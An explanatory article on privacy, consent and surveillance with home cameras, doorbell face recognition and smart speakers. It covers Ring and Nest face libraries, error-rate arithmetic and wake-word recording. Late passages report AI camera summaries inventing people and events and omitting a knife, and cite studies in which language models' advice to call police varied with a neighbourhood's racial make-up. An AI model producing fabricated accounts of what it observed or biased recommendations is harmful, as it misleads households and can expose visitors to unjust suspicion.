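# Cameras, microphones and recognition software in private homes: privacy, consent and surveillance

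## Detection devices in the home, and what privacy and consent mean there

A smart home has internet-connected appliances that gather information about the rooms and people around them, and either act on it or send it to somebody's phone. *AI Ethics in Smart Homes* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the wired systems that switched lights and heating in the late twentieth century. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa followed in the mid-2010s, and from the late 2010s manufacturers added software that learns the occupants' habits and flags unusual activity. The paper cites a market forecast that puts smart homes at about 19% of households worldwide in 2024 and 33% by 2028.

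Most of the ethical difficulty arises because one person usually buys the device and sets it up, and it then records everyone else who lives in the home, visits, works there or walks past the door.

### The devices and how common they are

An indoor camera films a room, often only when something moves, and lets its owner watch from elsewhere. A video doorbell has a camera, microphone and speaker, and films whoever comes to the door and often the pavement behind them. Smart speakers, such as the Amazon Echo, respond to spoken commands, and smart displays add a screen and often a camera. Motion sensors detect when someone moves. Radar sensors send out radio waves and read the echoes, so they can detect even a person sitting still, without producing a picture. Some robot vacuums also map the rooms they clean.

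The best recent figures come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 35% had a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell that uses AI and 13% a robot vacuum that does. In the same survey, 4% of those with a doorbell could not say whether it used AI. Estimates for video doorbells of every kind vary a lot. The review site Reviews.org surveyed 1,000 adults and put the figure at 39% of households, according to PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026). *Cameras at the Crossroads*, by the market research firm Parks Associates, gives 27% of households with internet, or roughly 33 million homes. Different samples probably explain much of the gap. The Reviews.org figure for indoor cameras is 24%, which is approximate because the sample was small.

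Researchers often sort these devices by purpose. You et al., who collected 2,289 papers published between 1985 and April 2024 and analysed 327 of them, identify five groups of sensor: security, environmental monitoring (smoke, gas), energy, health, and the condition of the building. This grouping works for engineers but matters less to the person in the room, because a camera installed to deter burglars and one installed to spot falls can record the same scene.

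### What the software does with a recording

The Pew survey described an AI doorbell as one that can "recognize a person or package". People use "recognize" just as loosely in everyday speech, for operations with quite different consequences.

Detection means that software registers that something of a certain kind is present, such as a person, a face, a parcel or a spoken word. A doorbell that sends the alert "person at the door" has detected someone without identifying them. Recognition attaches a name by comparing numbers computed from a face or voice with numbers already on file. Description puts the scene into words, such as "a man in a red jacket left a box on the step". Inference draws a conclusion about something no sensor captured directly, such as that the house is empty on Thursdays or that a couple has stopped sharing a bedroom.

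Household cameras can now combine person, pet and vehicle detection with face recognition, written summaries of events, crying detection and conclusions drawn from behaviour, according to *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK.

An old-fashioned bell also let the owner know that somebody had come, so detection on its own adds fairly little. Recognition gives the owner a record of who came and when. Description removes a protection that existed by accident, because nobody had time to watch a week of footage. Inference is the hardest to guard against because it concerns facts the person never displayed and doesn't need an intrusive sensor. Some thermostats already learn a household's heating patterns, which give a fair idea of when people are in.

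### Owners and bystanders

The owner here is the person who installs a device and controls its account and settings, regardless of who paid for it. Everyone else the device records is a bystander. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, uses the usual academic definition of a bystander as someone subject to data collection who neither owns the device nor has meaningful control over it. The word is slightly misleading, since it covers the owner's husband as well as a stranger on the street.

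He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, adopt a division of bystanders into live-in (relatives, tenants), visiting (friends, guests) and uninvolved (neighbours, passers-by), and count domestic workers as visitors. The domestic-worker study by He and colleagues treats these workers as a separate group, and its reasoning seems right. A guest who dislikes the camera in the living room can go home, if a little awkwardly, but a nanny who objects to it may lose her job and, if she lives in, her lodging.

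The same person can hold more than one of these positions. An au pair, for example, is both a live-in and a working bystander. All 18 workers in the UK study also used smart devices in their own homes, where they had more say over them. The Chinese study's review of earlier research found that family and friends were less worried than people who barely knew the owner. Yet people close to the owner can be recorded more, since a hallway camera may film a courier for ten seconds but a live-in partner every day.

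### What people want from the devices

People have decent reasons for buying home cameras. Parks Associates attributes demand to visible security at the entrance and peace of mind. It also says connected cameras proved useful during the California wildfires for checking on evacuated properties and documenting their condition for insurers. Whether doorbell cameras reduce crime is a separate question. PetaPixel reports a claim by Jamie Siminoff, chief executive of the doorbell company Ring, that AI could make neighbourhoods safer, but this is a prediction by someone who sells the product.

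For many owners, convenience is a weaker reason, but voice control can let someone with limited mobility turn on a light without waiting for another person to do it.

The most serious reason to install these devices is care. Sensors can detect a fall, track vital signs or show that an older person's daily routine has changed, and so help that person stay in their own home. In *Smart homes, private homes*, Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues (2017) note that developers usually justify such technology by the autonomy it gives people with long-term conditions. They report that some scholars consider giving up privacy for independence a fair trade, while others reply that constant observation pressures people to live by somebody else's idea of health, and so doubt that this is real autonomy.

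Giving up privacy for convenience or security is a trade only when the same person gets the benefit and loses the privacy. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* observes that users often voice general worries about privacy but then choose convenience or security, and an adult living alone is entitled to make that choice. A cleaner who is recorded for the owner's security has made no such trade. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) takes its title from this problem, in which one person's choice of technology can compromise another person's privacy.

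### Why the home is different

Most people put up with cameras in shops and stations, but philosophers give several reasons for treating the home differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* collects these under the name "local privacy". People go home to be alone, or to be with their families in a way they could not be in public. In both cases they take a break from the roles they play for colleagues, customers and strangers. They argue, cry, practise speeches and walk about half dressed.

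The philosopher Stanley Benn argued that a person's view of what he is doing may change radically once he has to see it through another's eyes. A perfectly secure camera may therefore still do harm just by being there.

Engineers seem prone to overlook the feeling of being watched. Birchley and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers on a large British project developing health sensors for homes, and found that they talked about privacy mainly as the unauthorised sharing of data and gave much less thought to this feeling. The exceptions were personal, such as a video specialist who would happily have had a camera in her own home but disliked the idea of a sensor that recorded speech. The study covered one project and mostly junior staff, so it cannot represent the industry, but engineers know how to work on leaks, and that may well draw their attention away from the harm of feeling watched.

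The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that the privacy of the home has served to hide violence against women and keep the state from intervening. The philosopher Anita Allen accepted that privacy can shield abuse but thought it wrong to reject privacy for that reason, since a home without it would be open to complete state scrutiny. Home cameras bear on this disagreement because footage might prove abuse, but an abuser who holds the account might also use the camera to watch a partner. Privacy protection therefore has to apply to each person in the house, because if it applied to the household as a unit, whoever runs the household would in practice decide what it means.

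### Two accounts of privacy

In a literature review, You and colleagues found much technical writing on home detection systems but little on their ethics. Their search covered English-language work in three collections, including ResearchGate, where researchers upload their own papers, so the sample is broad but incomplete. Their framework compares human with automated decisions on matters such as accountability, bias and transparency, and puts privacy first among its design principles. Building privacy into a product requires some idea of what privacy is, and two accounts dominate the discussion.

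The older account treats privacy as control over information about oneself. In 1967 Alan Westin defined it as the claim of people to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. Charles Fried added that this control matters because friendship and love depend on telling some people things that one withholds from others. The account explains well why a hidden microphone wrongs a person even if nobody misuses the recording. It is less useful for a recording of two people in a kitchen when one wants it deleted and the other wants to keep it. The recording is about both of them, so the idea of control doesn't settle whose wish should prevail.

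Helen Nissenbaum's account, contextual integrity, starts from the flow of information. Information moves appropriately when it moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, and a breach of those norms is a breach of privacy. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, describe a flow by five parameters. (The Stanford entry counts four, because it groups the people involved together and lists the context separately.) Suppose a friend sits in the owner's kitchen and says that she is leaving her husband, while an indoor camera is running:

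| Parameter | The friend tells the owner | The camera uploads the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the friend | the camera |
| Recipient | the owner | the manufacturer's servers, and anyone with access to the app |
| Subject | the friend | the friend |
| Type of information | her marriage is ending | the same, in sound and pictures |
| Condition of transmission | in confidence | under terms that only the owner accepted |

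The friend has good reason to object to the upload, even though the subject and the news stay the same. On this view she need not show that the news was secret, although she had just told somebody.

Apthorpe and colleagues used the five parameters to measure actual norms. They combined devices, recipients, types of information and conditions into 3,840 possible flows and asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable they were. Respondents generally rejected flows to anyone outside the home unless the device's owner had consented. Control can therefore be one of the conditions of transmission in Nissenbaum's scheme, so the two accounts are less opposed than they first look. But to keep the questionnaire short, the study asked only about information concerning the owner and left spouses, children, roommates and guests for later work. It therefore provides little evidence about norms for bystanders.

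A second, deeper worry is that the account relies on settled norms. A house can be the owner's refuge and the cleaner's workplace at the same time, so it is unclear which norms apply to a kitchen camera. Nissenbaum's general approach to new technology is to judge an information flow by the purposes and values of its setting, which helps only once people agree on what the setting is. Nissenbaum (2007) presents the theory as a framework for evaluating flows, and explicitly not as a full definition of privacy. The framework shows exactly where the owner and the cleaner disagree, which the control account does not, but someone still has to decide between them.

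### What counts as consent

Both accounts rely heavily on consent. Ethicists, drawing largely on medicine and research, generally hold that consent is valid only if the person is informed, understands the information, is competent to decide and is free to refuse. Each condition can fail while the others hold. A visitor may learn from a sticker by the door that a camera is running but not understand that software will label the clip with her name. A toddler or a person with advanced dementia may not be competent to agree. A live-in carer may understand the recording fully but have no real freedom to refuse it.

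Birchley and colleagues' recruitment for their own study is a fair example of proper consent. They approached 30 researchers, and the interviewer explained the study and answered questions before anyone signed a form. Participants could withdraw during the interview or afterwards. Ten of the 30 did not take part. Tapping "agree" in an app during setup is much weaker consent, and only the owner gives it. One competent adult cannot ordinarily consent for another, and studies of homes with these devices, discussed in a later section, find that owners often don't ask for other people's consent.

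### When watching becomes surveillance

The sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details for a purpose such as influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Glancing out of the window at a neighbour does not meet this definition. A father who checks the doorbell app every night to see when his daughter came in, and with whom, does meet it, even if he acts out of love. Calling a practice surveillance does not imply that it is wrong. A woman who tracks her mother's falls at night, with her mother's agreement, is also carrying out surveillance, and may be right to do so.

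It is hard to say whether a camera that records all day counts as surveillance if nobody watches the footage. Motion-triggered clips that are deleted unwatched after a week hardly amount to systematic attention to anyone. But if the camera also recognises faces and logs arrivals by name, the software is monitoring people in a focused and routine way, and it seems reasonable to call this surveillance even if the owner seldom opens the log.

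## How home cameras recognise faces and describe what people do

Before a doorbell sends the alert "Chris at Front Door", its software finds a face in the picture, turns the face into a list of numbers, compares that list with others on file, and picks either a name or the generic word "Person". How manufacturers set up these steps determines whose faces the software processes, how long they are kept, and how often the name is wrong.

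### From a picture to a name

Most face recognition systems follow much the same steps. *BWCFace* (2020), a study of face recognition with body-worn cameras, lists them as capturing an image, detecting the face, representing it and matching it.

Detection software marks the part of the frame that contains a face. It sometimes makes mistakes, and Google's Nest camera app has a category for pets, paintings and television screens that the software wrongly identified as people. A neural network then converts the face into a face template, often a list of 512 numbers. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to anything as simple as the length of a nose, so people can't interpret a template, and it is useful only for comparison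 with other templates.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two templates point in the same direction. For templates $a$ and $b$, each with $n$ numbers:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two templates point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. For example, if templates had only two numbers and Chris's stored template was (0.6, 0.8), a new face with the template (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against it, and a face with the template (−0.8, 0.6) would score 0.

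The software also needs a match threshold. According to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), searching a collection for any face always produces a top match, even if the person isn't in the collection. Without a threshold, the software would give every courier the name of the family member he most resembled. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested a typical arrangement, in which the software returns every stored face similar enough to meet the threshold, or nothing if none does.

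Raising the threshold means the software wrongly names fewer strangers but misses more of the people it should recognise. No setting avoids both errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that it is Chris. Scores also shift with picture quality and with who else is on file, which makes a threshold fixed in advance rather unreliable, according to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026).

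Another way to judge whether a person is on file is to check whether the closest matches are photos of the same person. In the experiments in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, which used mugshot-quality pictures, when the top two results were photos of the same person, there was about an 85% chance that the person searched for was on file. Home systems keep several photos of each person, so they could in principle do the same check.

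Blink, Amazon's cheaper camera brand, says on its *AI Feature* help page that notifications arrive slightly late because the system first tries to recognise the face. It can recognise up to five people in one event.

### Why the software has to scan strangers

With this method, a camera can't recognise the family without also scanning other people's faces. To establish that a face belongs to a stranger, the software has to make a template of it and compare that with the stored faces. The courier's face therefore goes through the same steps as the daughter's, and "Person" is the result when the scan finds no match. The software skips only people whose faces the camera doesn't capture well enough.

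A recognition system doesn't have to keep a stranger's face. It could compute the template, find no match and delete the template straight away, leaving the owner with an ordinary alert. Amazon's Ring stores the face instead. In the UK, once the owner turns on the feature, it automatically adds anyone who comes within range with a clearly visible face to the library, according to the British edition of Ring's *Familiar Faces (beta)* support page. Blink, Amazon's other camera brand, works the same way. This is convenient for the owner, who can scroll through recent faces and label the ones she knows. It also means that the software can link a man's visit on Friday to his visit on Tuesday before anyone has named him.

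### What Ring and Nest keep

Amazon's Ring launched Familiar Faces in the United States on 9 December 2025 and in the UK in April 2026. The owner has to switch it on, and recognition happens on Ring's servers. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), Ring promised a directory of up to 50 people, from relatives to regular delivery drivers. But according to the current US support page, *Familiar Faces (beta)*, unnamed profiles count towards the 50 as well as named ones, so passers-by at a busy address could use up many of the places.

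Ring says its 2K cameras can recognise faces up to about 3 metres away and its 4K cameras up to about 4 metres, while the older 1080p models that the UK version of the feature supports reach around 2 metres. This range keeps most pedestrians out of the face library where there is a front garden, but not where the door opens straight onto the pavement.

Ring has given different answers about how long it keeps an unnamed face. Before the launch, it told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, in reply to written questions that it removes an unnamed profile if the person doesn't reappear within the customer's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. The launch announcement gave the period as 30 days, and the US support page now gives it as 30 days "without recognition". The British page gives the same period and adds that Ring deletes all profiles, including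 named ones, after 180 days without recognition. Ring may have settled on the shorter period after it answered EFF. A class action disputes the stated periods, according to *Ring Lawsuit Claims 'Familiar Faces' Feature Violates 'Basic Notions' of Consumer Privacy*.

The condition "without recognition" probably matters more than the number of days. A tourist who asks for directions once disappears from the library after a month. When a window cleaner comes every three weeks, the month starts again on each visit, so his profile can stay for years even if nobody has named him. The library therefore keeps faces longest for people who have to come to the house regularly, often for work.

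Google calls its feature familiar face detection, although it recognises faces in the sense used here. When a Nest camera captures an unfamiliar face, the app should prompt household members to say whether they know the person, and they can then save or reject the face. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* says the software also uses "additional signals (body size, clothing color, etc.)" when the face isn't visible.

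| | Ring Familiar Faces | Google Nest familiar face detection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the face data is | Ring's cloud | The camera's own memory on newer models; the cloud for older Nest models and Walmart's onn cameras |
| What it uses | The face | The face, plus body size, clothing colour and similar signals |
| The library | 50 profiles, named and unnamed | One library shared by all the Nest cameras in a home |
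| Who can manage it | Only the account owner; shared users see the names | All home members, with limits for children under 13 |
| Faces nobody has named | Deleted after 30 days without recognition | The app asks whether the household knows them; members can delete them |

Google's newer cameras look better on storage, because the face data stays in the house and Google uses the cloud only for what it calls cleanup. The use of signals other than the face, such as clothing, makes the overall privacy comparison less clear. People who don't want to be recognised tend to assume that turning away or pulling up a hood is enough, but with Nest it may not be. Clothes change daily, so the colour of a coat is presumably most useful for linking sightings a few minutes or hours apart. It could also cause errors, for example when a teenager borrows her sister's jacket, and tests of face recognition don't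 cover errors of that kind.

Besides receiving alerts, owners of both systems can filter their video history by person. Ring lets them search for several people at once, and in its UK announcement Amazon suggests using the feature to learn when a teenager gets home from school (Amazon). Both companies advise owners to check whether the law requires visitors' consent.

### How often the name is wrong

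Owners might reasonably expect that software which is right 99.9% of the time would hardly ever misname a visitor. It depends on how many comparisons each visitor sets off. If the false match rate is FMR, the chance that one comparison does not produce a false match is $1 - \text{FMR}$. A stranger's face has to get through $N$ comparisons, one for each stored face, so the chance of at least one false match is:

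$$P = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for relating the two rates. This example assumes a library of 50 named faces and 40 strangers a day who come close enough for the camera to scan. The false match rates are also assumed, because a doorbell's real rate depends on a threshold that the owner can't see.

| Assumed false match rate | Chance that a stranger gets someone's name | Wrong names at 40 strangers a day |
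|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | about two a day |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | one in five days |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | one in 50 days |
| 0.0001% | 0.005% | one in 500 days |

The error rate in the top row, at 99.9% accuracy per comparison, is a nuisance, and those in the bottom two are hardly noticeable. If the software compares each visitor with five photos of every person instead of one template, $N$ is 250 and the 4.9% becomes about 22%, though the true figure would be lower because the photos aren't quite independent. However, NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms don't make $N$ separate comparisons. Some of them keep the error rate steady regardless of the library's size, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

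Owners want to know how far to trust an alert that names someone. Suppose people whose faces are saved in the system arrive ten times a day and the software names them correctly nine times. If it also makes 2,000 comparisons with strangers' faces, a false match rate of 0.1% would add about two wrong names, so nearly one named alert in five would be false. Fewer strangers or a stricter threshold would quickly reduce that share.

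### What NIST measures

On the pictures NIST uses, the best algorithms now do far better than the first row of the table. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*, from the trade publication Biometric Update, covers March 2026 results from a test of more than 350 algorithms that compare one photo with another. An algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs, well outside the leading group, but still matched the table's bottom row. It missed 1.08% of true matches with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million. Results are also improving in tests that search a large collection of photos. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company statement about its own results, ranks the company first in searches of 12 million mugshots and claims over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry.

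The averages hide differences between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports error rates by sex, five age groups and region of birth. (Region of birth stands in for race or skin colour, and only roughly.) The page separates two kinds of error, with different causes:

- False positives, in which the software takes two people for one, happen mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even in excellent photographs. Having too few people from a group in the training data can push that group's scores up.
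- False negatives, in which the software fails to connect two pictures of the same person, depend heavily on the photography. Under-exposure of dark skin, over-exposure of fair skin, or a camera at the wrong angle for a very tall or short person will all raise them.

A large 2019 NIST study found that many one-to-one algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. Some algorithms showed no such pattern, and the most equitable were among the most accurate. Overall error rates have fallen a lot since then, so the study's ratios may not describe today's products, but they are evidence that algorithms can differ greatly in fairness.

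The chance that a stranger is given a wrong name also depends on who is in the library, and NIST's paper extends the formula to let the false match rate vary with the groups of the stranger and each stored person. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the rate is 0.1% within a group and 0.005% between groups, and that a family's library has 40 faces from one group and 10 from another. A stranger from the larger group would get a wrong name about 4% of the time, and one from the smaller group about 1.2%. Strangers who look like the household are therefore more likely to be mistaken for one of its members. Age also affects false matches, and NIST's paper notes significant false matching between males and females aged roughly 12 to 20. A home with teenage siblings would be a hard test, because relatives look alike and make up most of a home library.

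### How far these figures apply to a doorstep

NIST's results apply only partly to home cameras, because it mostly tests portraits, mugshots and border photographs, while a doorbell takes wide-angle pictures of moving people in whatever light there is. Ring's support page lists hats, scarves, low light, quick movement and a badly placed camera as reasons for errors. Ring says it tests its models across gender, ethnicity, age and appearance, but the page gives no results.

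Misses will almost certainly be more common on home cameras than in NIST's tests. Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found that accuracy can fall sharply when the software searches for a blurred or low-resolution face among good photographs. The gap between men and women was then much larger than the gap between African American and white people. The lighting and angle problems that NIST describes also seem likely to be worse at a front door, where a camera fixed at about 1.2 metres films a tall man from below, possibly with the sun behind him. Faces in surveillance video may be only 16 to 32 pixels across, according to Luevano (2026), although Ring's short range should rule out most faces that small.

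Research appears to conflict on whether poor pictures lead to more false identifications. Cuellar and colleagues generated synthetic faces, degraded them in five ways and searched each against a set of 167, repeating this 256 times. False matches peaked when the pictures were close to their original quality and fell as they got worse. The highest miss rates were about 20 times the highest false match rates. Results were generally worst for Black women, who had more false matches in good pictures and, like Asian women, more misses in bad ones. But *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that sunglasses combined with blur led to a wrong top match for 4.5% of white women with one algorithm, and Bhatta and colleagues also found more false identifications in blurred images.

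I think the threshold explains most of this.

The sunglasses figure includes every case in which the wrong person was the best match, whereas Cuellar and colleagues counted only faces similar enough to pass a fixed threshold. Blurred faces tend to score low against everybody, so a doorbell with a strict threshold should usually label a visitor in a bad picture "Person". If a manufacturer loosened the threshold so that the camera recognised the family more often, the camera would also give more wrong names.

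When the software fails to recognise a resident, the owner gets a vague alert and looks at the clip. When it labels a stranger as a resident, the owner may not look. If she has turned off alerts for that resident, as Ring suggests people do for their own comings and goings, the stranger may trigger no alert. Ring in effect acknowledges this risk on its support page, where it advises owners to keep alerts on for everyone "for maximum security". A wrong name also stays in the history, where it can suggest that a former partner came to the door or that a son was home when he had said he was out.

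### From clips to a written log

Since late 2025 some cameras have also written descriptions of what they record. Google's version, Gemini for Home, is now available in 20 countries to subscribers on its most expensive home plan. The camera picks out key frames and sends them with the video to Google's cloud, according to Google's *Gemini for Home* post for developers. A model there writes a description such as "Person leaving package on porch". Home Brief sums up the day each evening, and Ask Home lets the user search the history in ordinary language.

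Ring has a similar description feature, which works with Familiar Faces. In *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*, Prospero (2026) reported in June that Apple was adding descriptive alerts too.

Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives sample searches such as "When did the dog walker come by?" and "Unfamiliar visitor." Descriptions of recordings can also mention nine kinds of sound, including footsteps, breaking glass, and screaming or crying, if something visible triggered the recording.

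Stored video already contains the information in a written log, but few people have time to watch it all. A log makes it easy to find out how often the cleaner sits down or which nights a husband came in after eleven. It also combines information that used to be separate, because one line can contain a name, an activity and a time, and a day's summary draws on every camera in the house. A search for a person in the face library returns every event that includes her, even if other people were there, so a search for the babysitter also finds whoever came with her. Text is also easy to copy into a message without the clip that would let the reader check it.

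Google restricts these features to adults who administer the home in the app. This stops children from searching the log, but it also normally prevents a nanny or lodger from seeing or correcting what it records about them.

### What the descriptions get wrong

In *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*, The Verge's reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy describes filling her house with Nest cameras for 72 hours in the autumn of 2025. The individual alerts were mostly accurate, with two major errors, including a dog described as a fox. The daily summaries were about 80% correct. One described her daughter enjoying Halloween with the trick-or-treaters, though her daughter wasn't at home. Another reported other people on the sofa with Tuohy and her husband on an evening the couple spent alone. The software called her husband's shotgun a garden tool and never mentioned the large knife she waved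 at the camera. She couldn't tell whether Google had designed it to avoid naming weapons.

Most of the invented details were added when the software turned a list of fairly accurate descriptions into a narrative summary. Errors at this stage are a problem because people read the summary instead of watching the clips.

Other reports describe similar errors. When a 9to5Google reviewer used a leaf blower, the software identified it as a rake partway through. Android Authority collected complaints from users, including one whose summary described people in a house that had been empty for 24 hours and another whose indoor camera reported passing headlights as a person moving about the room. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post them, so they don't show how common the errors are. Android Authority reported that Google has since stopped describing events in which the camera detected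 only motion and has shortened the summaries, but complaints about misidentified animals continued into 2026.

A better measure came in October 2026 from Wyze, which makes home cameras. Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHome*, gave 32 models 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 real clips that customers had posted on the company's forum. Guessing would score 25%. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, got 81.2% right, and its results varied a good deal by task:

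| Task | Gemini 4 Argon, % correct |
|---|---|
| What changed during the clip | 92.4 |
| Colour, clothing and other visible properties | 89.2 |
| What the person or animal intended | 87.2 |
| What kind of person, animal or vehicle it was | 78.5 |
| Where things were in relation to each other | 71.7 |
| How many there were | 66.1 |
| What happened first | 65.7 |

The models have improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two releases later in the same line, scored 70.4%, so newer models may no longer make some of the mistakes seen in 2025. But they still get counting and the order of events wrong about a third of the time, and a household would rely on both to settle who was there and who arrived first.

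The test may be too hard, because Wang and colleagues chose difficult clips, shrank the frames and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. It may also be too easy, because multiple choice gives a model no chance to describe people who are not in the video. Gemini and GPT models also drafted the questions, which may have favoured models from the same families, although nine people checked the facts against the video. For homes, the most important gap is that only 8% of the questions concern indoor footage, so the results are much less informative about cameras inside the home than about those covering porches and driveways.

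Some of the questions were about what the homeowner should do, including whether to report an incident. Gemini 4 Argon chose the expected answer 89.5% of the time, but earlier studies give reasons for caution about such advice. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed Ring videos to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet and asked whether to call the police. The models' recommendations often didn't match whether the video showed a crime, and they varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, found that models analysing surveillance video leaned towards normal explanations and often missed crimes. The models Jain and colleagues tested are several generations old. Wang and colleagues' guidelines excluded questions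 that depend on a person's appearance, demographic group or identity, so their benchmark can't show whether newer models still treat visitors differently according to who they are or where the camera is.

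## How microphones listen and what voice assistants keep

A smart speaker's microphone is on whenever the speaker has power and isn't muted, and software on the device analyses all the sound that reaches it. Most of that sound never leaves the device. When people disagree about whether speakers are "always listening", often some mean this analysis and others mean sending sound off the device.

### From a sound in the room to a stored recording

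The most detailed public account is *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020). The researchers broke into the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The speaker ran software from October 2019, so some numbers have probably changed since.

1. The device holds the last moments of sound in a temporary buffer and keeps overwriting them. The Echo's uploads started about half a second before the wake word, which is possible only if the device keeps a little of the past.
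2. A small program, less than 2 MB for the wake word "Computer", scores the incoming sound between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the wake word. The Echo accepted anything above 0.57. It classed scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and uploaded nothing. While it was playing music or on a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because its own noise makes a voice harder to pick out.
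3. After an accepted score, the light comes on and the device starts sending audio to the company.
4. A larger program on the company's servers checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, the servers tell the device to stop, by which time one or two seconds of sound have already gone.
5. If the second check succeeds, the servers turn the speech into text, work out the request and send back a spoken answer.
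6. The company stores the recording in the owner's account until the owner deletes it or a time limit runs out. In 2020 the histories that Amazon and Google showed to users included false starts that the second check had rejected.

Voice assistants are "always listening" in the sense that the first two steps never stop, but the company does not receive everything people say at home. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Traffic from the other assistants they tested showed the same pattern, except that a speaker made by the Chinese company Xiaomi seemed to upload near misses without lighting up.

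*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) compared film of smart speakers' lights with the recordings listed in users' Amazon and Google accounts. The two agreed in at least 96% of cases. In four cases a speaker lit up but the account showed no recording, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The paper also mentions a fault that once made Google's Home Mini transmit continuously. Only software keeps the sound in the room, so a bug could cause a speaker to send audio when it shouldn't.

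Young people interviewed for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) worried about constant listening and suspected that what they said influenced the adverts they saw. They may be partly right. According to *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026), Google and Amazon use profiles built from stored voice requests for personalisation and advertising. Asking a speaker about running shoes could therefore lead to adverts for running shoes. There is less support for the idea that mentioning them to a friend across the room would do the same. Dubois and colleagues looked for undocumented wake words and found no clear evidence of any.

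To stop television adverts from activating it, the Echo stored acoustic fingerprints of about 50 recordings, mostly current adverts for Amazon products. It periodically reported to Amazon which of these it had detected, which few owners would expect. Schönherr and colleagues warned that Amazon could use those reports to work out what a household watches.

### Voice profiles and sounds other than speech

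A voice profile is roughly the speech equivalent of a face template. Software computes it from a few phrases that the user repeats, and compares later speakers' voices with it. The assistant can then read out the right person's calendar and treat anyone who doesn't match as a guest.

A smart speaker wakes up whether or not the person speaking has a voice profile, because manufacturers want visitors to be able to use it. A guest can therefore set off a recording as easily as the owner can. The software also has to analyse the guest's voice to tell that it doesn't match a profile, just as a doorbell with face recognition has to analyse a courier's face.

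Schönherr and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that voice profiles are not a security feature, since a similar voice or a recording can fool them. The warning matters more now that a voice profile can control access to a home's camera history, which shows who came and went. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, people can search their Nest camera history by speaking to the assistant, and household managers decide whether to restrict this to voice-matched users or open it to everyone, including guests and children. Voice matching has presumably improved since 2020, but software that imitates voices has improved too.

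Some devices also detect crying, breaking glass or coughing, using a method similar to wake word detection. Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples. The software then cuts incoming sound into short stretches, measures how much energy each has at different pitches, and scores it for each kind of sound. If a score passes the threshold, the device sends an alert or saves a clip. Like face recognition, it can make two kinds of error, such as missing a real cry or reacting to one in a television drama.

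Sound detection differs ethically from voice commands because people don't address the device. A person can avoid saying "Alexa" but can't decide not to cough, and a log of coughs can reveal information about their health. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* that voice data can also reveal a speaker's emotional state and health. An owner has a good reason to set an alert for her baby's crying, but she may also learn from it that the babysitter has been crying.

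### How often speakers start by mistake

When a smart speaker misactivates, it starts recording although nobody said the wake word, and a company receives speech that wasn't meant for it. Dubois and colleagues played 12 Netflix series to a group of smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in the UK. The series ran for 134 hours and contained more than a million words. When a speaker lit up, the researchers searched the subtitles for the wake word and counted a misactivation if it wasn't there.

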